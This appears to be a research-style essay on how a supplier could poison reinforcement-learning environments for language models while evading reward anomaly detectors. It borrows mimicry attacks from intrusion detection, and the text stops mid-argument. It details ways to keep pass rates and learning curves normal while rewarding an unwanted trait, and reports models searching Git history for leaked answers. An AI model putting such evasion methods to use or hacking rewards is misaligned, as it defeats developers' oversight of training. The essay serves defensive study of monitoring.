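# Mimicry and low-and-slow poisoning against reward anomaly detectors

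## Bought training environments and the detectors that watch their rewards

Developers train large language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The tasks and scoring software come packaged as environments, many of which developers buy from outside suppliers. A supplier could tamper with an environment so that the model learns something the developer does not want. Every environment produces a stream of scores, called rewards, during training, so one easy defence is to monitor the rewards and investigate any environment where they look unusual. How much can a malicious supplier still do if it knows about this monitoring, and which kinds of monitoring would make its work difficult?

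### From rewards to learning

In one task from a coding environment, the model is asked to fix a bug that makes a test fail in its copy of a software repository. It can read and edit files and run commands. When it stops, a verifier (the program that decides whether an attempt earns reward) runs the tests and returns 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits with the recent progress of reasoning models.

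The model makes a whole group of attempts at the same task, say eight. A widely used algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, then computes an "advantage" for each attempt:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. The update makes the steps of an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, and its effect is stronger the further A is from zero. If two of the eight attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each pass gets an A of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one passes, it gets +2.65. If all eight pass, or none does, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people in the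 industry for the research institute Epoch AI, give this as the reason buyers want tasks that are hard but not impossible.

The formula doesn't account for how an attempt earned its reward, so an attempt that fixed the bug gets the same A as one that found the fix in a forgotten file. The formula also gives more weight to rarer successes, so on hard tasks a few wrongly rewarded attempts can change the model a lot while barely changing the average reward.

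An environment's pass rate is the share of attempts that earn reward at a given point in training. A reward curve plots the pass rate over training, or the average reward if scores can take values other than 0 and 1. Learning speed is how fast that curve rises. If the pass rate climbs from 5% to 45% over 200 training steps, the learning speed is 20 percentage points per 100 steps. These numbers are useful for monitoring mainly because a developer gets them as a by-product of training, without reading any attempts.

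### Who builds the environments, and who checks them

Specialized start-ups build many of the environments on sale. Older data companies such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now sell environments too, and the laboratories build some of their own. In TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*, a Chinese interview from October 2026, a researcher at the data company Scale AI describes the product as a complete package of a task, tools, a sandbox to run it in and a way of checking the result. The check may be code that tests whether the right database entry changed, or a written marking scheme that another model applies.

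Barber and Denain's interviewees put contracts at six to seven figures per quarter. A task usually costs $200 to $2,000. A website replica costs around $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product as complex as Slack. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones, so presumably many environments go to several developers. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, the products American vendors supply to Chinese laboratories include some reinforcement-learning environments. One poisoned product could therefore be used to train several unrelated models.

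Some of these suppliers are large. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from model developers, according to an American report relayed in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). Other suppliers are tiny, and buying can be informal. The Information reported that at some laboratories single teams or even single researchers sign their own contracts with data start-ups, while at OpenAI a central data team manages the suppliers. Where purchasing is that scattered, quite possibly nobody has a full list of what one supplier has delivered, which a developer would need to look for a pattern across that supplier's products.

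Buyers mostly check whether an environment is useful. Barber and Denain's interviewees named robustness against reward hacking, where a model earns the reward without doing the task, as the most important criterion. Several also wanted a minimum pass rate of 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If no attempt succeeds, a second person may try the task blind to show that it is feasible. Once the pass rate reaches around 70%, a developer might replace the task with harder ones. According to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), some laboratories also train with and without a supplier's data to measure what it adds, and they blacklist suppliers whose data turns out to be a mess. A poisoned environment could pass all of these checks, because it can also teach useful skills.

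The checking is often thin, too. Wright (2026), who has experience with reinforcement learning on Google's Gemini models, complains in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (With Examples)* of broken test software that makes the model worse. According to the post's introduction, one of the large laboratories' frustrations is that vendors don't read the model's attempts. There is some financial incentive to check more carefully, because bad tasks waste money spent on computing. The environment company Mechanize estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing per task during training, more than the task usually costs to buy.

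### Flaws without malice

In September 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi released its MiMo-V2.6 models with about 7,000 training tasks and their automatic graders, according to ClawBeat's *Xiaomi's affordable flagship AI leads the open models* (2026). On 14 November CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, reported that two thirds of the released environments had leaks in their Git logs. Git records a repository's changes, and in a bug-fixing task that record can contain the fix. The figure appears to come from an October analysis by Vals AI, an evaluation company. CMLKevin and Sun do not say how many of the environments came from outside vendors, and they have some interest in the problem looking big because they plan to audit environments themselves. The flaw is common, though. NIST, the US standards agency, describes the same flaw in SWE-bench Verified,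 a popular test of bug-fixing, where agents searched the repository history for later versions of the code. Huxiu reports that 59.4% of 138 audited tasks in that benchmark had substantial problems of some kind.

Leaks like these may already have taught models to look for leaked answers. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) put frontier coding models in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly all of them searched for it anyway, first in the repository history, then in Git's internal storage, then across the whole filesystem. Gui suggests they learned this in training environments that did leak. This explanation fits the known defects well, but the experiment did not test it, because Gui observed only the finished models and not their training.

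Accidental defects help a malicious supplier in two ways. A leak lets the pass rate rise without any gain in skill, so pass-rate curves vary more across honest environments and an odd curve stands out less. And if an investigator finds a leak in a suspicious environment, it reveals little about intent, because a large share of innocent environments also leak. Even a small fault can be enough. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, an out-of-date verifier that lacked a single rule gave the wrong decision in about 10% of 124,416 cases. The file would be the same whether someone omitted the rule by accident or on purpose.

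### A simple reward anomaly detector

The textbook way to catch an unusual environment starts with a baseline, a record of normal behaviour. Suppose a developer has 40 coding environments that it has reason to trust, and that at training step 200 their pass rates average 30%, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. A new environment from an outside supplier stands at 54% at the same step. Its standardized deviation, or z-score, is

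z = (observed value − baseline mean) / baseline standard deviation = (54 − 30) / 8 = 3

The developer picks a threshold, and any environment whose z-score exceeds it in either direction triggers an alarm. Someone then reads the attempts. The same calculation works for learning speed or any other number the developer records for all its environments.

The difficulty is where to put the threshold. A low one produces false alarms about honest environments, while a high one misses tampering. Say the developer has 500 environments and checks each of them 20 times during a run, which makes 10,000 checks. If honest pass rates follow a normal distribution around the baseline, and tampering adds a fixed amount to whatever the pass rate would otherwise have been, the trade-off for a single check looks like this:

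| Threshold (z) | False alarms in 10,000 honest checks | Chance of catching a 24-point rise | Chance of catching an 8-point rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | about 455 | 84% | 16% |
| 3 | about 27 | 50% | 2% |
| 4 | fewer than 1 | 16% | 0.1% |

Real numbers would probably be worse, because leaky environments produce more extreme pass rates than a normal distribution predicts, and so more false alarms at every threshold. Each alarm also takes the time of someone who can read the attempts and judge them, and such people are scarce. CMLKevin and Sun estimate that the main Chinese developers each have only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction. A developer in that position will tend to raise the threshold, and the table's last column shows what then happens to small shifts.

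Collecting more data on each environment does not help much. If the developer measures a pass rate of 30% from 512 independent attempts, chance accounts for an error of only about 2 points. Most of the 8-point spread comes from real differences between honest environments, and some of those differences exist because buyers asked for them. Barber and Denain's interviewees want tasks with varied pass rates, a few near 0% and others at 5% or 30%, so that the model always has something within reach. To shrink the spread, the developer has to compare similar environments, for instance only those of the same kind and starting difficulty. This leaves fewer environments in each baseline, which makes the baseline less certain.

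### What the supplier controls and what it can guess

A poison here is a deliberate change to an environment, meant to teach the model something its developer does not want. The aim may be a backdoor, which is unwanted behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. The supplier writes the verifier and the tasks, including the files and software around them. It also decides how many environments to deliver, in what batches, and with what later corrections.

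The supplier does not control the model, the other environments in the training mix or the training schedule. The developer decides when an environment enters training, how many attempts the model makes and when to drop a task. Often the supplier does not know how the customer uses its product. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be "pretty hard to answer" whether customers use the environments for reinforcement learning or to produce worked examples for supervised training. So the supplier can only design an environment and predict its reward curve, and the prediction depends partly on what the model learns elsewhere.

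This makes a supplier of bought environments weaker than some attackers in the research literature. In *Bait* (2026), for example, the attacker is a customer of a company that offers reinforcement learning as a service. The customer supplies the tasks and the reward function and also controls the sampling, so it can fix how often harmful tasks come up during training. A supplier can choose the proportion of poisoned tasks in its own delivery, but the developer may filter that delivery, reweight it or mix it with thousands of other tasks.

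The supplier can, however, guess a good deal. Buyers tell it what pass rates they want, which reveals part of the baseline. It can train an open model on its own environment and check the reward curve before shipping, and it can do the same with published environments, such as Xiaomi's, to learn what normal curves look like. Xiaomi also streamed the training of two then-unreleased models live to the public (TechNode, *Xiaomi livestreams MiMo-V2.6 reinforcement-learning runs*, 2026). A supplier that sells to the same developer for years also learns which deliveries draw complaints. A cautious developer should therefore assume that the supplier knows which statistics it monitors and roughly what counts as normal, but not the exact threshold or the results of any test the developer keeps to itself.

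With that much knowledge, a supplier can attempt a mimicry attack, a term from intrusion detection for an attack designed so that everything the detector measures looks normal. Such an attack is plausible against reward statistics, since *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports a backdoor that had almost no impact on training performance.

The attacker could also be one of the supplier's contractors or an outsider, rather than the supplier itself. Suppliers rely on large numbers of contractors, and Barber and Denain's interviewees described managing them and controlling the quality of their work as a bottleneck. A single contractor could poison only the tasks they work on, but an outsider who broke into a supplier could reach far more. 茄子 writes that Mercor suffered a supply-chain attack in March 2026 and that Meta then suspended its work with the company. Huxiu describes a leak of four terabytes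 of data, not altered environments, but an intruder who can copy a supplier's files may also be able to change them.

### Whether it has happened

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of someone deliberately poisoning a training environment. The nearest incidents involve ordinary malicious code. In November 2026, two releases of Microsoft's agent-framework, a software package for building AI agents, contained a program that stole cloud login credentials as soon as Python started, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*. That attack didn't involve rewards, but it shows that attackers are already tampering with software that AI developers install. The same month, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, discussed how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead to malicious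 actions such as remote code execution. This is closer to poisoning a training environment, but it concerns datasets and finished checkpoints rather than environments that hand out rewards.

The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because the market is largely private and skilled poisoning could pass for one of the many accidental defects. A better reason for calm is that a company that earns nine tenths of its revenue from model developers would risk nearly all of it if one of them caught it poisoning an environment. That argument applies to established suppliers, but not to their contractors, intruders in their systems, or a new firm set up for the purpose, which are probably the more likely sources of a poisoned environment.

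## Mimicry attacks on intrusion detectors

Computer security researchers have already been through several rounds of building detectors and finding ways to evade them. From the mid-1990s, they built monitors that learn how a program normally behaves and raise an alarm when it behaves differently, which might mean an intruder has taken it over. Other researchers then worked out how an intruder could act normally enough to avoid the alarm.

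### Learning what a program normally does

A program must make a request to the operating system, called a system call, to open a file, send data or start another program. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) recorded the system calls of programs that run with full administrator rights, because an intruder who controls one can do the most damage.

Their monitor slides a short window along the system calls of a normal run and stores which call follows which, and at what distance. It then slides the same window along new runs and counts the pairs that are missing from its database. In their example, a run of eight calls contains 18 pairs if the monitor looks three calls ahead. Replacing one call produces mismatches in four of those pairs, or 22%.

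Forrest and colleagues tested mainly on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They wrote 112 messages to exercise as many of its normal functions as possible, which produced over 1.5 million system calls. The database needed only about 1,500 entries, and hardly any new patterns appeared after the first 3,000 calls. With a window of six calls, other common programs were clearly distinguishable from sendmail, producing roughly 5–32% mismatches against its database.

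Attacks were harder to separate from harmless behavior. The successful ones produced between 0.3% and 4.2% mismatches. A harmless fault, in which two mail accounts keep forwarding a message to each other, produced 1.8%, a higher rate than two of the attacks. So no single threshold on the percentage could have caught every attack and ignored the fault. Thresholds on pass rates have the same problem.

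Forrest and colleagues designed the monitor to ignore much about the calls, including their timing and arguments (the details of each request, such as which file to open), because they wanted to see how well a simple definition of normal would work. They expected it to miss intruders who used somebody else's account and attacks that exploit split-second timing, because the program would make its usual calls in both cases.

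### When a mimicry attack exists

None of those test attacks was designed to evade detection. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) described the mimicry attack, which an intruder who has studied the detector could use, and gave an exact condition for when one is possible.

Let A be the set of all call sequences that the detector accepts, and M the set of all sequences that achieve the intruder's goal. A mimicry attack exists if and only if

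A ∩ M ≠ ∅

that is, if at least one sequence belongs to both sets. The defender can try to make A smaller, but at some point honest behaviour falls outside it and causes false alarms. The intruder can try to make M larger by finding more ways to do the same harm.

Enlarging M turned out to be easy. Suppose the intruder needs to open a file and then write to it, and a very simple detector checks only which call directly follows which. Its database doesn't contain "write" directly after "open", so the attack raises an alarm. But the database does contain "read" after "open", and "write" after "read". The intruder can therefore avoid the alarm by reading zero bytes from the file before writing to it, which has no other effect.

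Wagner and Soto used the term "no-op" for such a call, and found that an intruder can turn nearly any system call into one. They found only six exceptions on Linux. A call with an invalid argument usually fails without doing anything, and the detectors of the time did not check whether calls succeeded. Because an intruder can insert any number of no-ops before, between and after the harmful calls, M contains infinitely many sequences, and only one of them has to lie in A for the attack to go undetected.

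The intruder can compute that sequence without trial and error on the victim's machine. Whether Forrest's detector accepts a call depends only on the previous five calls, so a simple state machine can represent the detector exactly, and standard algorithms can find the sequences in both A and M. Wagner and Soto's program did this in under a second.

### The worked attack

Wagner and Soto tried the method on pH, a descendant of Forrest's monitor that also slows a suspicious program down. The delay doubles with every mismatch among the last 128 calls. The target was wuftpd, a file transfer server. They trained pH on hundreds of large downloads over two days and confirmed that it detected a publicly available attack on the server.

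At first their search found no way to disguise that attack, because three of its calls never occurred in the server's normal behaviour and padding could not hide them. Two of these were needed only to open an interactive session for the intruder. Wagner and Soto dropped the session and had the attack add a new administrator account to the password file instead, which would do similar harm. In a few hours they found a sequence of about 135 calls, only eight of which carried out the attack. The sequence had no mismatches, so pH would have accepted it at any threshold.

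This evidence has limits, most of which Wagner and Soto list. They checked the sequence against the learned database with a stricter detector related to pH, but did not build it into a working attack. They tested one attack on one program with one detector. They did not measure how well an outsider could guess a machine's database without having seen the machine.

They argued that a rough guess at A would be enough. An intruder can look at several similar machines and use only the behaviour common to all of them, because the disguise only has to fit inside A, not cover all of it. I think this argument also applies to reward curves.

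 A supplier doesn't need to know everything that a developer counts as normal, only one kind of curve that certainly is.

### Traces of the break-in

Wagner and Soto assumed that the intruder can take control of the program without leaving a trace in its system calls. Later experiments on four vulnerable Linux programs showed that this assumption is often wrong. Before the takeover, the intruder has to put the program into a vulnerable state, for instance by logging in and sending malformed commands. The program is still running its own code then, and the system calls it makes in response to the unusual input can look abnormal.

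In those experiments, the steps before the takeover would have given the whole attack an anomaly rate of 3% to 25%, even if everything afterwards had looked normal. For one backup tool, the disguised part had an anomaly rate of only 0.4%, but the whole attack had a rate of 46%. With a detector like pH, a cluster of early mismatches can slow the program so much that the harmful part never runs. The intruder can change what happens after the takeover fairly freely, but changing what happens before it may require finding a different vulnerability.

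Developers who monitor environments they bought will probably get less help from this. A malicious supplier has no break-in to hide, because the developer installs the environment voluntarily. Only an outsider who broke into the supplier would leave traces of a break-in, and those would be on the supplier's machines.

### Checking where the calls come from

The next detectors recorded more about each system call. When one part of a program calls another, the program stores in memory the address to return to afterwards. These return addresses show which part of the program led to a system call, so a detector can check whether it came from a legitimate place. The check also seemed to limit an intruder to a single system call, since control would then return to the legitimate program.

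In *On Gray-Box Program Tracking for Anomaly Detection*, Gao, Reiter and Song (2004) measured how much harder this makes mimicry. They trained detectors on four server programs, using between four and nine million system calls, and searched for the shortest undetected sequence that would add an administrator account. For one version of the Apache web server, the intruder needed 28 calls if the detector checked return addresses and remembered one previous call. No undetected sequence existed if the detector remembered two or more previous calls.

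The intruder also has to supply false return addresses that fit the imitated behaviour. For another of the servers, these addresses took up a few kilobytes in some configurations, which may be more than will fit in the vulnerable part of memory. Collecting the addresses for detection lengthened a standard computing job by only about 6%, and Gao and colleagues recommended that detectors always collect them.

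But they also showed that an intruder can forge the return addresses, because the detector reads them from the program's memory, which the intruder can already write to by then. Their attack worked on a small demonstration program and got past a detector implemented by the people who had proposed checking return addresses. As a partial remedy, they suggested randomizing the program's memory layout.

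Kruegel, Kirda and colleagues (2005), in *Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis*, then automated the most difficult step, which is to get control back after each system call. With their tool they attacked three small programs without triggering either of two detectors that checked where calls came from. They also tried three widely used servers, starting from 100 random points in the code of each:

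| Program | Starting points from which the tool found a way to regain control | Time for all 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apache web server | 83 | 12.4 seconds |
| FTP server | 93 | 0.3 seconds |
| Mail server | 88 | 1.2 seconds |

These tests suggest that the step is usually possible in real software, though they were not complete attacks on the three servers. Most failures came from the random starting points, where the tool lacked information that a real intruder would normally have. Bruschi, Cavallaro and Lanzi later proposed, in *Static Analysis on x86 Executables for Preventing Automatic Mimicry Attacks*, defending against the automated attack by analysing the program's possible paths in advance.

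Return addresses made mimicry harder and sometimes impossible, but they were limited as evidence because the intruder could write them. Reward monitoring has a similar weakness because the supplier writes the verifier that produces the pass rate the developer monitors.

### Checking what the calls ask for

Forrest's monitor ignored the arguments of system calls, so it could not distinguish a request to open an ordinary file from a request to open the password file. Mutz, Valeur and colleagues, in *Anomalous System Call Detection*, built a detector that examines these arguments and ignores the order of the calls. It checks features such as the length, character mix and structure of a file name, then combines the results into a probability that the call is part of an attack.

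The length check shows how a measurement can make padding useless. If normal names have mean length μ and standard deviation σ, a longer name of length l gets the score

p = σ² / (l − μ)²

and a low score is suspicious. With a mean of 30 characters and a standard deviation of 10, a name of 130 characters scores 100 / 10,000, or 1%. Adding more characters only lowers the score. Adding harmless calls doesn't help the intruder either, because the detector judges each call separately.

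On a standard set of test data from 1999, the new detector caught all 25 relevant attacks and raised 39 false alarms. A detector of Forrest's type missed three of the attacks and raised 208 false alarms. The added measurement therefore separated attacks from honest behaviour better, rather than simply making the detector more sensitive.

Mutz and colleagues also ran an attack on wuftpd, and their detector flagged 86 of its calls. They argued that Wagner and Soto's technique would not have hidden any of these. Padding would not have hidden them, but 84 of the 86 were requests to start another program, which Wagner and Soto had removed from their attack. Wagner and Soto's version might still have been caught, since it opened the password file and many of its no-ops had strange arguments. Mutz and colleagues acknowledge that an intruder who can do the harm with normal-looking arguments remains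 a problem. They suggest running their detector alongside one that checks sequences, so that the intruder has to get past both at once.

### What resistance to mimicry costs the defender

In *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?*, Inoue and Somayaji (2006) argued that the field had sacrificed too much to resist mimicry. A detector that distinguishes more kinds of behaviour needs more training before it has seen all the honest ones, and until then it raises more false alarms. Somayaji had helped to build both Forrest's monitor and pH, so he was partly defending his own work, but the statistical point is sound. It also applies to reward baselines built only from very similar environments. However, the results of Mutz and colleagues show that these drawbacks are not inevitable if the new measurement is informative enough.

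Some designers avoided false alarms by working out from a program's code everything it could legitimately do and accepting all of that as normal. Inoue and Somayaji object that such a detector also accepts malicious code that was in the program from the start. A monitor that learns from observed behaviour can detect some of this code. They cite a remote-login program with a back door that system-call monitoring could detect, even though the back door was already there during training. Presumably nobody used it during training, so its calls were not among those the monitor had learned as normal.

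This objection is decisive for bought environments, because the possible attacker wrote the code. A developer can't treat all the behavior built into a supplier's environment as normal.

Inoue and Somayaji also questioned how much mimicry mattered in practice. They judged that only one of the successful attacks in Forrest's original tests could reasonably have been disguised through mimicry. The others exploited features or errors in the programs' own code. They recommended several simple detectors that observe different things, each tuned to raise few false alarms, rather than one complex detector.

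### Mimicry and its neighbours

Mimicry is only one way to defeat a detector. In *Adversarial attacks against intrusion detection systems*, Corona, Giacinto and Roli (2013) point out that a detector is part of the system under attack, so an attacker can target it as well as hide from it. The table applies four easily confused kinds of attack to the simple reward detector described earlier, which has a baseline pass rate of 30%, a standard deviation of 8 points and an alarm at z = 3. Any pass rate above 54% or below 6% therefore triggers an investigation.

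| Attack | Example with pass rates | Effect of lowering the threshold to z = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mimicry: the measurement looks normal | A poisoned environment stands at 31% | None, because z is only about 0.1 |
| Staying below the threshold: the measurement is odd, but not odd enough | A poisoned environment stands at 50% | Catches it, because z is 2.5, but also raises many more false alarms |
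| Corrupting the baseline: the attacker changes what counts as normal | Extreme environments get in among the trusted ones | Helps only partly, because the baseline itself is wrong |
| Flooding: the attacker causes so many false alarms that people stop investigating | A supplier delivers dozens of odd but harmless environments | Makes it worse |

The most important distinction for choosing a defence is between attacks that stay below the alarm threshold and attacks that cause no mismatches. Some versions of Forrest's detector raise an alarm only at the seventh mismatch, so an intruder can cause six without triggering it. A stricter threshold would prevent this, but it would not have stopped Wagner and Soto's sequence, which caused no mismatches. To detect such a sequence, the defender has to measure something other than mismatches.

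An attacker can also combine these methods. Mutz and colleagues warn that too many false alarms desensitize the people who handle them. If these alarms lead a developer to raise its threshold, a supplier has more room to stay below it.

*Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) distinguishes attacks during training, such as poisoning, from evasion at the time of detection. In that literature, the poisoned model is usually the detector. Here, the supplier tries to poison the language model that the developer is training, and only needs to evade the reward detector. The same environment can therefore be a poisoning attack on the language model and an evasion attack on the detector.

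### Two lessons to test on reward data

A detector constrains only what it measures. Wagner and Soto give the example of a hijacked mail program that changes "is" to "isn't" in every third email from a company's chief executive. The program makes no unusual system calls, so no monitor of system calls could detect the change. A poisoned environment would be just as hard to detect from reward statistics if the model could learn the unwanted behaviour without earning reward more or less often.

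Experiments can test whether A, the set of environments whose reward statistics look normal, overlaps with M, the set of environments that teach the model the poison. If teaching the poison always makes the reward statistics look abnormal, A and M do not overlap and monitoring works. Otherwise, the developer has to add measurements until the sets no longer overlap, or at least until the overlap contains only weak attacks.

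Unlike Wagner and Soto's intruder, who could simulate the detector and know in advance that a sequence would pass, a supplier can only predict its reward curve. The supplier may therefore need a safety margin, which could limit how much poison it includes.

The second lesson is that a detector must be judged against an attacker who knows how it works. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs's principle, after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Wagner and Soto made the same assumption about intrusion detectors, reasoning that the software for a popular detector would leak sooner or later. Keeping the details secret may delay an attacker, but a defender can't easily tell when an attacker has learned them.

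Tests with clumsy poisoning therefore provide little evidence that reward monitoring is safe. In a fair test, the simulated supplier has the list of monitored statistics and a good sample of reward curves from unpoisoned environments, and can adjust its environment before delivery. The developer can still keep some things secret, but they should be easy to replace once someone learns them, like a cryptographic key. For example, the developer could keep secret which environments it has randomly chosen to inspect, but it should not depend on hiding the fact that it monitors pass rates.

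## Matching the pass rate and learning speed of honest environments

Wagner and Soto computed a sequence of system calls that would carry out an intruder's attack without raising an alarm. A similar disguise seems possible for rewards. A reward detector works from summaries, such as the pass rate and how fast it rises, and many reward rules produce the same summaries. What a model learns depends on which attempts earn reward, not only on how many do. If this is right, a supplier can change what an environment teaches while keeping its summaries normal.

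The claim about summaries is true by definition for the simple detector described earlier, which uses one pass rate per environment at each check. But the developer also has the attempts themselves and can choose to use more than that rate. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), models trained on programming tasks whose tests wrongly accepted some programs. The overall result stayed within a margin fixed in advance, yet nearly half of the wrongly given reward went to programs with real bugs. That reward was concentrated on tasks whose tests an inspection could have flagged beforehand. Per-task figures would therefore have shown a problem that the average did not.

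### Eight attempts under two reward rules

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a coding task. Four are correct, four have an unrelated trait such as unusually long comments, and two are in both groups. An honest verifier rewards the four correct attempts, while a poisoned one rewards the four with the trait.

Both verifiers give out four rewards, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5 under each verifier. A rewarded attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and an unrewarded one has an advantage of −1.

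| Attempts | Correct | Trait | Advantage when correctness earns reward | Advantage when the trait earns reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | yes | no | +1 | −1 |
| 3 and 4 | yes | yes | +1 | +1 |
| 5 and 6 | no | yes | −1 | +1 |
| 7 and 8 | no | no | −1 | −1 |

A detector that records the pass rate gets 0.5 in both cases. Even a detector that stores all eight advantages, but not which attempt each belongs to, gets the same list. But training pushes the model in opposite directions in the two cases on attempts 1, 2, 5 and 6.

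There are 70 ways to choose four attempts out of eight, so 70 different patterns of reward give a 50% pass rate on a single task. Most follow no rule that a model could learn, but a supplier needs only one pattern that does.

What would happen to the model's coding under the poisoned verifier? Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a simple equation for this kind of question. It uses a number called Youden's index:

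J = (share of correct attempts that earn reward) − (share of wrong attempts that earn reward)

If p is the share of wrong attempts, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, then p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²

Wrong attempts die out when J is positive and take over when it is negative. When J is zero, there is no systematic change. Rad and colleagues trained a small model on Python problems with deliberately noisy rewards, and accuracy on new problems did switch from rising to falling around J = 0.

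In the example, the poisoned verifier rewards two of the four correct attempts and two of the four wrong ones, so J = 0. The trait should spread while correctness drifts. This is a first approximation, because the equation assumes that the verifier's mistakes depend only on whether the attempt is correct. But it suggests that such a crude poison has a weakness, because it raises the pass rate without making the model better at coding. A laboratory could discover this by comparing models trained with and without the supplier's data.

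### Matching the whole curve

A detector can also compare pass rates over time, so matching them at one training step is not enough. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives how the pass rate on a task changes under GRPO when rewards are 0 or 1. The advantage formulas depend only on the pass rate, now written p. The advantage is √((1 − p)/p) for a pass and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a failure.

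The pass rate in one round of training then determines the pass rate in the next. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the relation is

pₙ = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p₀)/p₀) · exp(−1 / (β √(pₙ₋₁(1 − pₙ₋₁)))))

where p₀ is the starting pass rate and β sets how strongly training holds the model close to its starting point. With p₀ = 50% and β = 2, the pass rate goes from 50% to 73% and 76%, and then levels off at about 76%. It follows this curve whether the verifier rewards correct code or long comments. In this idealised setting, a supplier who matches the starting pass rate gets the rest of the curve for free, and monitoring the learning speed adds nothing.

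Mroueh's result depends heavily on the idealised assumptions that each round finds the best possible model and can make any attempt more or less likely independently of the others. A real network uses one set of weights for everything it does, and it learns some behaviours far more easily than others. Two rules with the same starting pass rate can therefore produce different learning curves in practice, and a detector based on learning speed relies on that difference.

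### Which attempts earn the reward

The best evidence that the choice of attempts matters comes from Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small models on sums of decimal numbers and made the verifier err in various ways. With a correct verifier, the share of right answers rose from about 20% to about 90%. When the verifier made moderate numbers of random mistakes, training took longer but reached roughly the same accuracy.

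The outcome was different when the verifier also accepted every answer that contained a particular word, and it depended on the word. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, gives a final accuracy of 64.3% for one word and 0.6% for another, compared with 85.6% for the correct verifier. The models had adopted the whole style of answer in which the word usually appears, rather than just inserting it into otherwise unchanged answers. One style came with mostly sound reasoning and the other with invented results.

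Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with what they call conditional advantage, the average advantage that a perfect verifier would have given to the attempts that show the trait. For the long comments in the example above, it is (1 + 1 − 1 − 1) / 4 = 0, so the trait neither helps nor hurts. In their experiments, rewarding a common trait whose conditional advantage was negative made accuracy collapse, while rewarding a common trait whose conditional advantage was positive usually held accuracy at a mediocre level. Rare traits with a negative conditional advantage gradually disappeared during training.

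They also found that a verifier that makes fewer mistakes can do more damage. One variant accepted wrong answers close to the right one, on either side. Another accepted only those on one side, which halved the range of wrong answers that earned reward. Models trained with the one-sided variant ended up worse, apparently because they learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

These results support the claim that which attempts earn reward can matter more than how many do. However, they come from one arithmetic task and two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, and the experiments did not try to keep the pass rate normal. In several experiments, nearly every attempt soon earned reward, which even a simple detector should catch.

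Experiments with random rewards complicate the claim. In one that Gupta and Joshi review, random rewards improved a Qwen model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, against 29.1 points for correct rewards. If only the choice of attempts mattered, the model should have learned nothing from random rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that random and wrong rewards did little for a Llama model, or made it worse, and attributes the Qwen gains largely to memorization of the test problems. Others attribute the gains to details of the training algorithm, and the dispute is unresolved. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two versions of a model trained on the same attempts with the same random rewards, and one changed more than the other.

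So what a model learns also depends on the model, which makes it harder for a supplier to know in advance what a model will learn from a poisoned environment. This doesn't help the detector, because the summaries still contain no information about what the model learned.

### Predicting another company's training run

A supplier's trial runs on an open model are only a rough guide to the developer's run, and training runs are hard to predict even with much better information. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 682 real training runs. They gave forecasters the first 20% of each run, along with its settings, a description and parts of its code, and had them predict the rest. A score of 0 meant a forecast was no better than repeating the last observed value, and 1 was perfect. The best language model scored 0.66 on the smooth loss curves of ordinary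 training, but 0.43 on the reward curves of reinforcement learning. The best method that used only the curve scored 0.13 on the reward curves.

A supplier would normally have neither the beginning of the curve nor the settings. Its own trial runs should help, because adding related runs reduced the error in Zhao and colleagues' loss curve forecasts by 39%. The attack in *Backdoors in RLVR* also used stand-in models to select its poisoned samples. But chance can change the outcome even when everything else stays the same. Gupta and Joshi describe ten runs against the same exploitable judge that differed only in their random seed. In five of them, the model learned to fool the judge and its real performance collapsed, but this did not happen in the other five.

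The developer has the same difficulty. Because honest curves are hard to predict, a baseline has to allow for a wide range of them, and the supplier only has to land somewhere inside it. Take the earlier detector, with an honest average of 30%, a standard deviation of 8 points and alarms for deviations of more than 24 points. Suppose the supplier aims for 30% and its prediction errors follow a normal distribution:

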